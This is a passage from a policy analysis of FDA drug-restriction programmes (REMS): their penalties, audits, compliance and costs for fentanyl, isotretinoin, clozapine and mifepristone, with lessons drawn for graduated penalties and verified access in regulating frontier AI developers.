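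Inflation adjustments have raised these amounts. *Penalty adjustment and table*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (the eCFR), listed them in August 2026 as $377,701 per violation, $1,510,803 per proceeding and $15,108,023 for violations that continue after notice. At these rates, a sponsor that ignored the notice would reach the $15,108,023 ceiling in the twelfth 30-day period. The maximum fine would not deter the breach worth $200 million in the invented example above, even if the FDA imposed it every time.

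These fines apply only to sponsors, not to doctors who skip a required step. A REMS therefore depends on the sponsor's willingness to exclude noncompliant prescribers and pharmacies, even though the sponsor makes money from their orders.

Prosecutors can seek further penalties when a company breaks a REMS. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Drug Maker Aegerion Agrees to Plead Guilty*, Aegerion Pharmaceuticals broke the REMS for its drug Juxtapid from December 2012 to December 2015. Juxtapid treats a rare inherited disorder that causes extremely high cholesterol, but it can damage the liver, so the REMS was meant to educate prescribers and limit the drug to patients whose diagnosis was consistent with the disorder. Prosecutors charged that Aegerion gave doctors incomplete and inaccurate information about how to diagnose the disorder, promoted the drug for high cholesterol in general,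 and filed a misleading assessment of the REMS with the FDA.

In September 2017 Aegerion agreed to plead guilty to two misdemeanours (Dunn, Florence and colleagues, 2017, *Aegerion Settles Criminal and Civil Probe of Promotional Practices*) and to pay $7.2 million in criminal fines and forfeiture. It agreed to pay another $28.8 million to settle claims that it had caused government health programmes to pay for improper prescriptions. It also accepted a permanent injunction and five years of outside reviews. The U.S. Department of Justice announced no sanction that reduced the group of patients to whom Aegerion could sell Juxtapid.

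The judge thought the criminal fine was too low and objected that the deal gave no restitution to victims. *Drugmaker Aegerion's Plea Deal Rejected as Too Soft* (Bloomberg Law, 2017) reported that the fine was $6.2 million, while sentencing guidelines suggested between $18.5 million and $30.9 million. *U.S. judge sentences Novelion's Aegerion in drug marketing case* (Raymond, 2018) reported that the judge accepted a new deal in January that let him decide the amount. He kept it at $7.2 million but ordered some of the company's payments to go to victims.

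Aegerion's case also shows how much a REMS relies on what the sponsor tells the FDA. The scheduled assessment is supposed to show whether a programme works, but Aegerion wrote a misleading one. Three former employees sued Aegerion on the government's behalf in 2013, four years before the settlement, and received $4.7 million of the proceeds.

The provisions of American law that set the REMS fines also contain a sales restriction that works as a penalty. If a shop repeatedly breaks the federal rules on selling tobacco, the FDA can issue a no-tobacco-sale order, which bars the shop from selling tobacco but doesn't restrict the rest of its business. Fines come first and rise with repeated violations. For a shop with an approved training programme, the current maximum rises from $365 for a second violation within a year to $14,602 for a sixth within four years. The FDA must offer a hearing and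 consider how serious the violations were, how culpable the shop was, and the shop's history. A permanent order must allow the shop to ask the FDA, after a set period, to change or end it. This scheme is much closer than a REMS to a graduated penalty for AI developers, although a shop is far easier to inspect than a frontier developer and far fewer people depend on it.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

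REMS show that a regulator can have a workable option between full access and withdrawal. The RAPS textbook *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies for US Drug Development* quotes the view that the ability to adjust a REMS replaced the FDA's binary choice with "more tiered, nuanced controls". Alosetron and natalizumab support this, since both returned to patients after a complete stop. They are weaker evidence on whether a regulator with such an option acts sooner, because in both cases the company had already withdrawn the drug.

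Much of the procedure could also carry over to AI. A regulator could publish its reasons for each limit, review the limit on fixed dates and keep it in force during an appeal. Certifying prescribers resembles verified access, and requiring a test result before a pharmacy dispenses a drug resembles checking a customer's purpose before unlocking a capability. An AI developer that serves its model from its own computers can close an account immediately, whereas a drug company cannot take back tablets a patient already has. But most AI users, unlike doctors and pharmacists, have no professional licence to lose if they cheat.

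A sponsor's conduct can lead to a stricter REMS, but only indirectly. Under the statute, evidence about how well a programme is working counts as new safety information. If a sponsor fails to train doctors and patients are harmed as a result, the FDA can require stronger measures, but only on the grounds that the existing ones no longer control the risk. A breach that did not make patients less safe might bring a fine, but it would not justify a tighter REMS.

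We can learn little from REMS about whether the threat of a restriction makes companies obey other duties, because a company whose drug is inherently toxic cannot avoid a REMS by behaving well. Evidence on compliance and safety under REMS concerns only whether restrictions work once they are in place.

The legal threshold does not transfer to frontier AI either. The FDA can impose ETASU only where it could otherwise refuse or withdraw the drug, so the power to withdraw backs every such programme. Most frontier models need no approval, and many breaches a regulator would want to penalise would not justify taking a model off the market.

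The severity of a REMS and the conditions for lifting it also depend on the drug's risk and the burden on patients, not on the sponsor's conduct. The FDA lifted its restrictions on rosiglitazone because researchers reanalysed a trial, and it is easing the thalidomide programme to spare patients and pharmacies unnecessary work. Neither decision required a company to show that it had corrected any misconduct.

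Under a law written like section 505-1, a regulator could not restrict a model just because its developer had concealed an incident, since the concealment would not change the balance of the model's benefits and risks. The regulator could only fine the developer, unless the legislature had also given it a power similar to the no-tobacco-sale order.

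## Were REMS restrictions obeyed, and did they make drug use safer?

Compliance with REMS was sometimes poor and often unknown. In the programme for fast-acting fentanyl, between a third and just over half of patients, depending on the product, received a drug they should not have been given under the rules. The manufacturers did not report removing any doctors for this. Some other programmes may have worked much better, but the FDA has often lacked the evidence to tell.

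### What the audits found

The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, has reviewed REMS twice. The earlier report, *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data to Determine Whether REMS Improve Drug Safety* (2013), covers 49 programmes whose sponsors had submitted at least one assessment by the end of 2011. The auditors read each sponsor's latest assessment and recorded what the FDA's reviewers had concluded from it, but did not test the programmes themselves.

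| Strictest element of the programme | Met all goals | Did not meet all goals | FDA could not tell | FDA gave no verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETASU | 1 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 19 |
| Letters and other communication to doctors | 2 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 19 |
| Patient leaflet | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 11 |
| All programmes | 7 | 21 | 17 | 4 | 49 |

Only one of the 19 programmes with ETASU met all its goals, though a programme that missed one goal may still have prevented injuries. Many of the goals concerned knowledge of the risks. Of the 21 programmes that fell short, 14 had failed to make patients sufficiently aware of the risks and 12 had failed to make prescribers sufficiently aware.

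The 17 programmes that the FDA could not judge are just as troubling. In eight cases the sponsor had left out necessary information, in five the FDA doubted the quality of the sponsor's surveys, and in three the assessment came too early to show anything.

23 of the 49 assessments lacked information that the FDA had requested. One sponsor did not state how many pharmacies it had barred for breaking the rules, or how much of the drug it had shipped compared with what patients had ordered. Those figures could have revealed violations, but the FDA could not require them. When it approves a REMS, it sends the sponsor an assessment plan listing the evidence it wants, but the plan is not binding.

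The FDA did not enforce the binding duties either. Ten sponsors missed their deadlines by 3 to 70 days, and seven of the 19 ETASU assessments omitted an evaluation that the law required. The FDA had taken no enforcement action over any REMS assessment since the programme began in 2008. Its reviewers had found 22 deficiencies in an earlier round of assessments, and 19 remained in the next round.

The inspector general recommended that the FDA ask Congress for power to enforce its assessment plans, and that it consider taking a drug off the market if repeated changes to its REMS failed. By 2020 the FDA had carried out four of the report's seven recommendations, but not the one to ask for enforcement power.

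The second audit, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA's Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2020), examined two opioid programmes up to 2017. One covered fast-acting fentanyl. The other, for extended-release and long-acting opioids such as OxyContin, mainly offered doctors voluntary training and restricted nobody. Sponsors never reached half of their training targets. By the 60-month assessment, they had trained 88,316 prescribers against a target of 192,000.

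Sponsors reported that overdoses and other harms from long-acting opioids had fallen. The FDA found that both the harms and the prescribing had been falling since before the programme started, so it could not credit the programme with the decline. Psychiatric News (2019) reported that independent researchers who obtained the FDA's documents also found it unclear whether the programme was working. In 2018 the FDA changed the programme's goal from reducing harm to educating doctors. Education is easier to measure, but the inspector general pointed out that it does not necessarily reduce misuse.

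Late feedback made the programme harder to fix. The FDA took more than a year to tell the sponsors that the methods in their 36-month assessment were inadequate. By then their next assessment was due in five weeks, and they used much the same methods.

By September 2019 the FDA had not found a violation of either opioid programme. It told the auditors that a REMS can miss its goals through no fault of the manufacturer, and that it would then usually change the programme. The FDA can fine a sponsor or declare its drug misbranded, which makes the drug illegal to sell. The HHS Office of Inspector General considered these measures not necessarily practical for simple violations and warned that they could reduce access for patients who need the drug. Ayres and Braithwaite described the same difficulty for regulators whose only penalty is revoking a licence. The difficulty arose here within a programme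 of restrictions, because the FDA had no convenient small penalty for a sponsor that ran its restrictions badly.

The HHS Office of Inspector General's audit, *FDA's Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies*, made four recommendations. The audit's online record now lists all four as closed, two in April 2024 and two in March 2025. The FDA had refused to make opioid training compulsory, and the inspector general accepted an alternative. The inspector general also counts the recommendation to seek stronger powers as implemented. This means the FDA took steps to seek them, but Congress may not have granted any.

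### Fast-acting fentanyl

Fentanyl is an opioid 50 to 100 times as powerful as morphine. Transmucosal immediate-release fentanyl (TIRF) products are lozenges, tablets and sprays that deliver it quickly through the lining of the mouth or nose. The FDA approved them only for sudden bursts of pain in cancer patients who already take opioids around the clock. These patients are opioid-tolerant, meaning their bodies have adapted to regular doses. Even a small amount can stop the breathing of someone who isn't opioid-tolerant.

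From March 2012 a shared REMS required doctors, pharmacies, distributors and patients to enrol before they could prescribe, supply or take a TIRF product. Doctors and pharmacists had to complete training, and patients had to sign a form about the risks. A main goal was to keep the drugs from patients without opioid tolerance.

Rollman, Heyward and colleagues (2019) based *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy* on 4,877 pages of FDA documents, which they obtained through a freedom of information request. The documents included six assessments by the manufacturers, the FDA's reviews of them, and letters between the FDA and the manufacturers. They ran no new statistical analysis, and the FDA had redacted some of the safety data.

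People in the programme scored well on the manufacturers' knowledge surveys, but few of those invited took part. The FDA and the manufacturers had agreed that 65% correct answers would show adequate understanding. After five years, 88% of the pharmacists and 92% of the prescribers surveyed knew that patients without opioid tolerance must not take the drugs, and 89% of the patients knew that only tolerant people should. The manufacturers stopped each survey at about 300 answers per group, and over five rounds only 5.8% of the prescribers they contacted responded before the cut-off. Doctors who answer a survey about a safety programme may well be more careful than those who ignore it.

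Insurance claims gave very different results. The FDA asked for an analysis of them in August 2015, more than three years after the programme began. In December 2015, the manufacturers reported that 12,916 of 25,322 patients (51%) had not been taking enough opioids beforehand to count as tolerant. The inspector general's audit gives 42% for the same assessment. A year later, separate analyses of each product put the share between 34.6% and 55.4%.

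Claims data miss prescriptions that patients pay for in cash, so some of these patients may have been tolerant, but this probably explains little of the gap. *Assessment of Potentially Inappropriate Prescribing of Opioid Analgesics Requiring Prior Opioid Tolerance*, a 2020 study, added electronic health records and doctors' notes to claims data and found little further evidence of tolerance.

The programme had graduated penalties for doctors, from a notice to a warning, suspension and finally removal. The manufacturers' plan listed prescribing to a non-tolerant patient as a violation, yet in five years they reported no case of it and no doctor removed for it. They looked for violations in call-centre reports, the enrolment database and similar sources. Their own claims analysis, however, suggested that thousands of patients were at risk.

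The FDA had loosened the rule early on. Doctors originally had to sign the statement "My patient is opioid tolerant". After manufacturers and some doctors complained that the requirements restricted clinical judgement, the FDA let doctors state instead that they understood which patients count as tolerant. A doctor could truthfully sign the new statement and still prescribe to a patient who was not opioid tolerant.

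Many doctors also prescribed TIRF products for pain unrelated to cancer. In the fourth year, 34% of those surveyed said they did so for chronic pain. This was less clearly disobedience, because such prescribing is generally legal and the FDA said in 2018 that the programme was not necessarily meant to stop it.

#### Did the programme change prescribing at all?

The rates of improper use after five years could have been even higher without the programme, so high rates do not prove that it had no effect. Fleischman, Auth and colleagues (2019), in *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program*, tested for an effect with an interrupted time series, which projects the trend from before a policy and checks whether the results depart from it once the policy starts. They used 99,601 TIRF prescriptions paid for between 2010 and 2014 by Medicare, the US health insurance scheme for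 older and disabled people. One of the researchers worked at the FDA.

TIRF prescribing had been falling by 1% a month before the programme began, then immediately dropped by 26.7%. Opioid prescribing as a whole did not drop, so the programme very likely caused the fall. TIRF prescribing started to rise again after about a year. Over the whole period after the launch, it trended upward by 2% a month, which brought it back close to its earlier level, although fewer doctors were writing the prescriptions.

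The recovery coincided with a surge in sales of one spray, Subsys. Fleischman and colleagues cite reports that its manufacturer used aggressive and possibly illegal sales methods and helped doctors and patients through the REMS requirements. In May 2019, a federal jury convicted company executives of bribing doctors to prescribe it. A manufacturer determined to sell its drug could evidently treat the REMS as paperwork.

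The most encouraging result is that a smaller share of first TIRF prescriptions went to patients with no known opioid tolerance. The share was about 30% before the programme, dropped by more than a fifth when it began, and then kept falling by about 2% a month. Rollman and colleagues reported much higher figures, but the findings are compatible because the definitions of tolerance and the groups of patients differed. The Medicare researchers counted patients as non-tolerant only if their opioid use was too low in all five periods checked before the prescription, which ranged from 7 to 90 days. The manufacturers looked only for a sufficient supply immediately beforehand. The programme could have improved prescribing and still left a great deal of dangerous use.

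The programme was much worse at specifically reducing prescriptions to patients without cancer, who received 72% of them. Prescribing initially fell by 27.0% for these patients and by 26.9% for cancer patients, for whom the drugs were intended. Under a looser definition of cancer, the programme looked slightly better targeted, but only for a time. Its initial effect was therefore close to a general cut in volume, which burdened proper and improper users about equally.

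The reported outcomes for patients are even worse, though harder to interpret. The inspector general reported that up to 57% of 291 deaths in the manufacturers' fourth-year data may have involved unapproved uses. The FDA found that abuse and other serious outcomes per prescription rose after the programme began. The programme did not necessarily cause this rise, since doctors and manufacturers may have become more likely to report such cases.

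#### A stricter version, too late to judge

In December 2017 the FDA concluded that the programme was not meeting its overall goal or most of its objectives. It announced stronger rules in March 2019, approved them in December 2020 and planned to start them in March 2021, more than five years after the claims data first showed the problem. In Psychiatric News' *Study Finds REMS Program for Fentanyl Formulation Inadequate*, Fleischman said that "we shouldn't have to wait seven years" for action on a failing programme.

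FDA's *Questions and Answers* describes new rules that required evidence about each patient instead of a general promise. Doctors had to document a patient's tolerance with every outpatient prescription, and the pharmacy had to verify it before supplying the drug. A registry of all outpatients would record overdoses and addiction.

There was little chance to find out whether the tighter REMS rules worked, because the manufacturers stopped making all TIRF products at the end of September 2024, when fewer than 150 patients were still taking them. The FDA had not asked them to stop. Pain News Network's *Cancer Patients Abandoned When Fentanyl Painkillers Discontinued* reports that more than 4,700 patients took the drugs in 2017, and quotes one who blames the tighter REMS for driving doctors away. The rules may partly explain the decline, but the drugs were also very expensive, and the FDA's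 commissioner said in March 2019, before the new rules took effect, that prescriptions had already fallen sharply.

An AI regulator that limited a model to certain uses could easily repeat the original programme's mistake. The enrolment system controlled who could prescribe, but it took the doctor's word for why the drug was prescribed. Verified access to a model would have the same weakness if customers gave their identity and ticked a box about their intended use, and nobody checked that against what they did. Like a REMS sponsor, the developer would also be policing its own paying customers, so a regulator would need its own access to the usage data.

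### Thalidomide and isotretinoin

Programmes to prevent birth defects have some advantages over the fentanyl programme, because the harm is specific and a pregnancy test can detect the danger before a pharmacist dispenses the drug.

The programmes for thalidomide, lenalidomide and pomalidomide have a good claim to success on these grounds, because they use required pregnancy tests and don't rely only on promises from doctors and patients. They also cover relatively few patients. *What Is the Best Approach to Reducing Birth Defects Associated with Isotretinoin?* (2006) noted that none of the drugs then under such strict programmes, including thalidomide, was prescribed as widely as the acne drug isotretinoin.

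It is less certain how much the rules themselves achieve. The 2013 audit covered the thalidomide and lenalidomide programmes, but it does not name the one ETASU programme that met all its goals. Even a very low number of exposed pregnancies would not prove that the rules work, because many patients take these drugs for multiple myeloma, a cancer mainly of older people, and the history of thalidomide would make most doctors careful even without a REMS.

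Isotretinoin is a harder test because it can cause severe birth defects and many of its users are young women. Manufacturers tried several programmes to prevent these defects. The last, SMART, had limited success, so the FDA asked for a stricter one. That programme, iPLEDGE, has been in full operation since 2006. It requires every wholesaler, pharmacy, prescriber and patient to register in one database. Women who could become pregnant need negative pregnancy tests before treatment and every month during it, and must use two forms of contraception or commit to abstinence.

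Patients taking isotretinoin still became pregnant. *Compliance with the European Pregnancy Prevention Programme in Isotretinoin Treatment* (2025) gives more than 4,600 reported pregnancies between 2006 and 2017. The rate peaked at 0.65% in the first year and then settled between 0.3% and 0.5%. In comparative data cited in the paper, iPLEDGE does not appear to have significantly reduced fetal exposure compared with SMART, though the fall after the first year might mean that the programme improved with practice.

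One of the before-and-after studies shows how difficult that comparison is. It covered women of childbearing age in the Kaiser Permanente health system in California who took isotretinoin between March 2004 and February 2008, two years on either side of the change. *Isotretinoin; A review on the Utilization Pattern in Pregnancy* reports 29 exposed pregnancies in 9,912 courses of treatment, or about 2.9 per 1,000. If the courses were evenly divided between the two programmes and iPLEDGE halved the risk, the study would have found about 19 exposures before the change and 10 after. But even if iPLEDGE had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. A study of nearly 10,000 courses could therefore fail to detect a halving of the risk.

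The same review describes a study of prescription claims from 2004 to 2008, which found that isotretinoin prescriptions fell after iPLEDGE began. Slightly more women took contraceptives alongside the drug at first, but the pattern of contraceptive use did not change significantly over time. Fewer prescriptions probably meant fewer exposed pregnancies in total, but as with alosetron, that would not make the drug safer for each woman who took it.

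Canada is a useful comparison because its programme is voluntary. Doctors there are supposed to obtain written consent and two negative pregnancy tests before treatment, and patients to use two reliable forms of contraception. *Using Natural Language Processing to Examine the Uptake, Content, and Readability* describes a study of 59,271 female patients in four provinces, which found between 3.1 and 6.2 pregnancies per 1,000 users during treatment. The American rate after the first year is similar, at 3 to 5 per 1,000.

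This casts some doubt on how much the compulsory rules add, but the figures are not strictly comparable. The Canadian researchers searched health records for pregnancies, and their count was twice as high under one definition of pregnancy as under another. The American total includes only reported pregnancies, so it may leave many out.

Europe tightened its rules for isotretinoin and related drugs in 2018. *Impact of the 2018 revised Pregnancy Prevention Programme*, a study of health databases in Denmark, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain, found that pregnancies during treatment became less frequent in every database but one, though only one of the declines was statistically significant. The researchers could not check whether doctors had obeyed the pregnancy-testing rule, because most of the databases held few or no test records. In the one Spanish database with usable figures, about 5% of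 prescriptions followed a recorded test, both before and after the change.

These results are modest because a test before each supply can stop a woman from starting another month of treatment while pregnant, but it cannot stop her from conceiving during that month. Preventing conception depends on contraception, and the programme relies on patients' reports of it because it cannot observe its use. Restrictions work best when someone can check for the dangerous condition itself at the moment of access.

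### Why it is hard to tell whether a programme works

A REMS normally applies to every patient in the country from the same day, which leaves no group outside the programme for comparison. The FDA approved 199 programmes between 2008 and 2011, 74 of them at the same time as the drug itself. For those 74, there was no earlier period without restrictions in which to measure the harm.

Programmes for older drugs could have had such a baseline, but often nobody had collected the data. When the FDA evaluated the isotretinoin programme in 2011, officials and companies complained that they lacked figures on use before it began. The inspector general found the same gap in data on unsafe switches between fentanyl products. The effect of the opioid programmes is also harder to isolate because, while they were running, states were setting up databases to monitor prescriptions and doctors were adopting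 new prescribing standards.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems, as the Medicare study did by comparing its results with both the earlier trend and other opioids. Stronger designs are also possible. Pink Sheet's *REMS Assessment Challenges Shine Through In Opioids Review* reports that the FDA's outside advisers wanted studies that follow people over time and possibly a randomised trial. For example, a regulator could run a randomised trial by introducing a new requirement in randomly chosen regions first.

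Sponsors, however, mostly measure whether the programme is running. In *Adaptation for Regulatory Application* (2020), Toyserkani, Huynh and Morrato, who all had FDA affiliations, examined the assessment plans for 18 ETASU programmes approved between 2014 and 2018. They found that 58% of the 540 measures in the plans concerned implementation and operations, such as the date a website went live, and only about 5% concerned health outcomes. These plans all date from after the 2013 audit, which had called for the FDA to find reliable ways of measuring effectiveness.

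Process measures are useful because the sponsor needs to know at once, before patients die, if uncertified doctors are writing prescriptions. But these measures can show little by themselves about whether a programme is working. The fentanyl programme was failing in its fifth year, even though it had enrolled 8,151 prescribers and 42,665 pharmacies by then.

Harm is also hard to count directly. *Signal mining and analysis of adverse events associated with Isotretinoin*, published in July 2026, found 4,641 reports specifically about pregnancy in two large American and European databases of side effects. These reports show that exposed pregnancies remain a problem, but they cannot give the risk per patient because they do not include how many people took the drug. A stricter programme might produce more reports, because monthly tests catch pregnancies that would otherwise have ended unnoticed.

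Recent work has done more to improve the methods than to settle whether the programmes work. *Physician experiences with and perceptions of risk evaluation and mitigation strategy programs* (2023) described the evidence on whether ETASU programmes work as mixed. *REMS Logic Model* (Toyserkani, Robottom and Morrato, 2025) offers a framework for building drug safety into clinical practice. The framework may help sponsors plan better programmes, but it is not evidence that existing ones reduce harm.

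A regulator would have some advantages in evaluating restrictions on a frontier model. A restriction imposed as a penalty after release has an earlier period for comparison, which many REMS lack, and a developer running the model on its own computers can log every request. The regulator could compare dangerous requests before and after the restriction, or introduce it earlier for some groups of customers than for others. It would still have to look beyond the developer's logs, because users who moved to a competitor or an open-weight model would no longer appear in them but would be no less dangerous.

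The regulator would find it much harder to measure whether the penalty deters misconduct. Only a handful of companies would be subject to it, and their managers are too few for the statistical methods researchers used on fentanyl prescriptions. The regulator would have to rely on studying each case closely, for example by checking whether a restricted developer then reported its incidents on time and whether its competitors changed their procedures.

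## What have REMS restrictions cost, and who has paid?

Much of the burden of REMS has fallen on doctors, pharmacists and patients, mainly as extra work and delayed or missed treatment. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the total. Some sponsors have profited from the restrictions on their own drugs by using them to keep competitors out. A restriction meant as a penalty does little to deter a company if the burden falls on its customers.

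### Who does the work

The sponsor runs the programme, but clinics and pharmacies do most of the daily work. According to *Implementation and Use of Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies Programs in Practice*, a review of research published up to July 2021, they handle certification and enrolment, prescribers may need to make sure that the right tests are ordered, and pharmacists may need to obtain an authorisation before filling the prescription. Staff often record the same step in both their own system and the sponsor's. In January 2022, 41 of the 62 active programmes required certified dispensers, 39 required certified prescribers and 29 required patients to enrol. The rules also kept changing, with 32 to 63 modifications a year over the previous seven years.

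There is very little evidence on how much time all this takes. The review started with 299 citations and found only seven studies that measured the effect of a change in how staff handled a REMS. Four of the seven were conference abstracts, and only three gave figures from before the change. None reported the time, resources or money that the change required.

The most useful estimate of time comes from a simulation in which researchers ran 10,000 invented pharmacy claims through an automatic check of whether the patient, prescriber and pharmacy had enrolled in an opioid programme. For a REMS covering 30 million prescriptions, they estimated that the automatic check would take 4,000 hours in total, or about half a second per prescription. Using a website or an automated phone line would take pharmacists 1.5 million hours, or three minutes per prescription. No real pharmacy used the system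 in the study, but the estimate suggests that the burden depends heavily on how the sponsor builds the check. Pharmacies seem to prefer the quicker option. After the thalidomide, lenalidomide and pomalidomide programmes introduced an online portal as an alternative to phoning, the portal's share of confirmations rose from 67% in the second quarter of 2014 to 98% two years later.

Kostrzewa (2021), in *Optimization of REMS Program Compliance in a Large Academic Health System*, describes compliance work at one Wisconsin hospital network. Its pharmacists reviewed all 74 REMS programmes then active and found that 47 contained requirements an institution might have to act on. They also spent about six months developing a tool that prompted staff to document each REMS drug given to an inpatient. In the following year, staff completed this documentation in only 41% of 777 admissions. This figure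 probably understates compliance, because more than half of the admissions involved a drug whose main rule was a 15-dose limit, which the hospital enforced in other ways. Kostrzewa does not report how many hours staff spent on the project.

Hospitals' own spending can also determine whether a programme works. At one children's rheumatology clinic, doctors ordered a pregnancy test at only 11% of visits where they prescribed mycophenolate, a drug that can cause birth defects. After the clinic added an automatic reminder to its records system, the share rose to 79%. The drug's REMS did not change, so most of the improvement probably came from the clinic's software, which the sponsor did not build.

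### Clozapine

Clozapine is the only drug the FDA has approved for schizophrenia that has not responded to other treatments. In rare cases, it causes severe neutropenia, a dangerous shortage of the white blood cells that fight infection. *Impact of 2025 REMS discontinuation on clozapine prescribing* (Preusch, Hill and colleagues, 2026) reports that 17 patients in Finland developed the most extreme form in 1975, six months after the drug arrived there, and eight died. Several countries withdrew clozapine, and the United States did not approve it until 1989.

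A blood test can reveal a falling cell count before the patient has a serious infection, so American pharmacies could dispense clozapine only after seeing a recent result, a rule doctors called "no blood, no drug". Patients needed a test weekly for six months, every two weeks for the next six months, and then monthly for as long as they took clozapine. In 2015 a single REMS replaced the manufacturers' separate registries.

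The rule made sure somebody looked at the test result, but a missed appointment or a clerical error could leave a patient without medicine. Stopping clozapine suddenly can bring psychosis back. In November 2021 the manufacturers moved the programme to a new system, which required prescribers and pharmacies to certify again and doctors to re-enrol their patients. Many could not get into the system or reach its call centre. Within days, the FDA announced that it would not object if pharmacists dispensed clozapine without the programme's authorisation. The FDA never resumed full enforcement, so the programme's main safeguard was optional for more than three years before the agency abolished the programme.

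Isotretinoin patients had a similar experience four weeks later, when the iPLEDGE programme moved to a new website. The site locked out doctors, pharmacists and patients, and some callers waited for hours. Patients who could become pregnant had only seven days after a pregnancy test to collect the drug, so a delay could force them to repeat the test or interrupt their treatment. In mid-January 2022, the manufacturers offered a tool for restoring access. Neither drug had become more dangerous, but a software fault had nearly the same effect as revocation for the people locked out.

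An AI regulator that relied on verified access would run the same risk. If the system for checking users failed, hospitals entitled to use a model could lose it overnight. The regulator should decide in advance how to handle such a failure, so that it doesn't have to decide in a hurry, as the FDA did for clozapine.

#### Did the programme keep patients from treatment?

About 20% to 30% of people with schizophrenia may have the resistant form that clozapine treats, but Preusch and colleagues report that fewer than 10% generally receive the drug in the United States. Population-adjusted clozapine prescriptions among Medicare patients fell by 18% between 2015 and 2020. According to *Clozapine and Regulatory Inertia*, clinicians, patients and carers said at an FDA hearing in November 2024 that delays had led to worse symptoms, hospital stays and, in some cases, suicide attempts.

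This testimony shows that the programme seriously harmed some patients, but not how many. The REMS cannot explain all of clozapine's low use, because prescribing varied up to nine-fold between American states under the same federal rules. Doctors also worry about the drug's other side effects, and many patients dislike frequent blood tests.

In a national survey described in *Physician Experiences With and Perspectives on Clozapine Prescribing*, two-thirds of the prescribers who responded thought the programme's positive features outweighed the negative ones. They valued the drug information and the conversations with patients that the tests prompted. But the survey covered only doctors who prescribed clozapine, so it could not show how many others had avoided the drug because of the paperwork.

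The FDA's advisers voted 14–1 at the 2024 hearing to end the requirements. In February 2025 the agency announced that it no longer expected anyone to take part in the programme, and it formally ended the REMS that June. It did so because it had concluded that warnings on the label were now enough to manage the risk, and because it wanted to improve access and reduce the burden on the health system. *Discontinuation of the Clozapine Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy* explains some of the evidence. The risk of severe neutropenia is highest in the first month and minimal after a year. In a large group of patients who had taken clozapine for more than a year, those tested every three months were at no greater risk than those tested monthly. The FDA still recommends the old testing schedule, but pharmacists no longer have to withhold the drug when a result is missing.

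#### What happened after the programme ended

Preusch and colleagues examined the health records of 201,335 adults with schizophrenia or a closely related disorder between January 2024 and May 2026. Before March 2025, an average of 9.9 per 10,000 patients not already taking clozapine started it each month. Afterwards the average was 15.0, and by April 2026 the rate had reached 26.5. The rate did not jump when the FDA made its announcement, but it rose steadily afterwards.

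The average number of patients starting clozapine each month fell from 154 to 140. The rate rose because its denominator, the number of patients in the records, shrank by around 40%. The number of people with schizophrenia did not fall that much in a year, so the records may have been incomplete or some hospitals may have stopped contributing data. If the patients who remained in the records were more seriously ill, the rate could have risen even though doctors had not changed how they prescribed.

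The study therefore gives only weak evidence that ending the REMS helped more people get clozapine. It also did not count cases of neutropenia, so it cannot show whether patients became less safe. The FDA had made the authorisation optional years earlier, and some of the benefit may have come then. In another survey that Preusch and colleagues cite, only 20.5% of 155 psychiatric nurses said they were likely to prescribe clozapine once the REMS was gone. A restriction that lasts for decades can shape professional habits that may persist long after the regulator lifts it.

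### Mifepristone

Mifepristone, taken with a second drug, misoprostol, is the most common method of abortion in the United States. The FDA approved it in 2000 and has since relaxed the rules several times. Patients no longer have to collect the drug in person and can receive it by mail. The remaining REMS requires prescribers and pharmacies to be certified and each patient to sign an agreement.

Canada has gone further in lifting restrictions on mifepristone. When the drug reached the Canadian market in January 2017, prescribers and pharmacists had to train and register, and only physicians could dispense it, according to *What motivates primary care providers to prescribe mifepristone medication abortion?*. Since November 2017, doctors have been able to prescribe it like other drugs.

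*Abortion Safety and Use with Normally Prescribed Mifepristone in Canada* (Schummers, Darling and colleagues, 2022) used Ontario health records covering about 315,000 abortions. It compared the trend from January 2012 to December 2016, before mifepristone was available, with the period from November 2017 to March 2020, when the drug was available on a normal prescription.

| Outcome in Ontario | Before mifepristone | Normal prescription |
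|---|---|---|
| Abortions per 1,000 women aged 15 to 49 | 11.9 | 11.3 |
| Share of abortions by medication | 2.2% | 31.4% |
| Severe adverse events | 0.03% | 0.04% |
| Any complication | 0.74% | 0.69% |
| Ectopic pregnancy found after the abortion | 0.15% | 0.22% |

None of the three safety measures changed significantly after adjustment for differences between the groups. Pregnancies that continued to delivery despite an attempted abortion became more common by 0.08 percentage points. *Trends in Abortion Rates in Ontario, Canada* (Schummers, Dunn and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up covering 2012 to 2022, found that the abortion rate had been falling before mifepristone arrived and gradually rose afterward.

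The 2022 study is good evidence that abortion stayed safe when doctors could prescribe mifepristone normally. It is less direct evidence about removing restrictions, because the earlier period had no mifepristone at all and the study left out the months when Canada restricted it. The safety figures also cover every abortion, and most were still surgical, so a modest rise in complications among women who took the drug might not show up in them. Canada required an ultrasound before treatment until April 2019, so the study provides little evidence about mailing the drug to women whom nobody has examined, which is the main dispute in the United States.

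#### How each side reads the safety data

Opponents of the current American rules argue that an in-person visit catches dangers that a remote consultation can miss. Texas Alliance for Life (2026), an anti-abortion group, lists undetected ectopic pregnancies (which grow outside the womb and can be fatal), pregnancies further along than the patient believed, and a blood-type mismatch that can endanger later pregnancies. In a May 2026 ruling quoted by The Washington Times (2026), a federal appeals court described mailing mifepristone as a practice "whose safety the agency admits was inadequately studied".

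Supporters of wider access to mifepristone cite decades of research on hundreds of thousands of patients. UCLA Law's *The Mifepristone Litigation and Federal Action Tracker*, which favours wider access, argues that the FDA regulates the drug far more tightly than others with similar safety records. It also notes that more than 260 researchers rejected the report that prompted the FDA's latest review. That report, published in 2025 by the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank, used insurance claims to put the rate of serious adverse events at almost 11%, compared with less than 0.5% on the drug's label. Much of the gap comes from different definitions of "serious". Critics objected that the report counted emergency-room visits that may not have involved serious harm, and that others could not check its data.

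The published research favours the supporters on the drug's overall safety. The effect of dropping the in-person visit is harder to measure, because complications are rare and women who choose a remote consultation may differ from those who visit a clinic.

#### The legal position in December 2026

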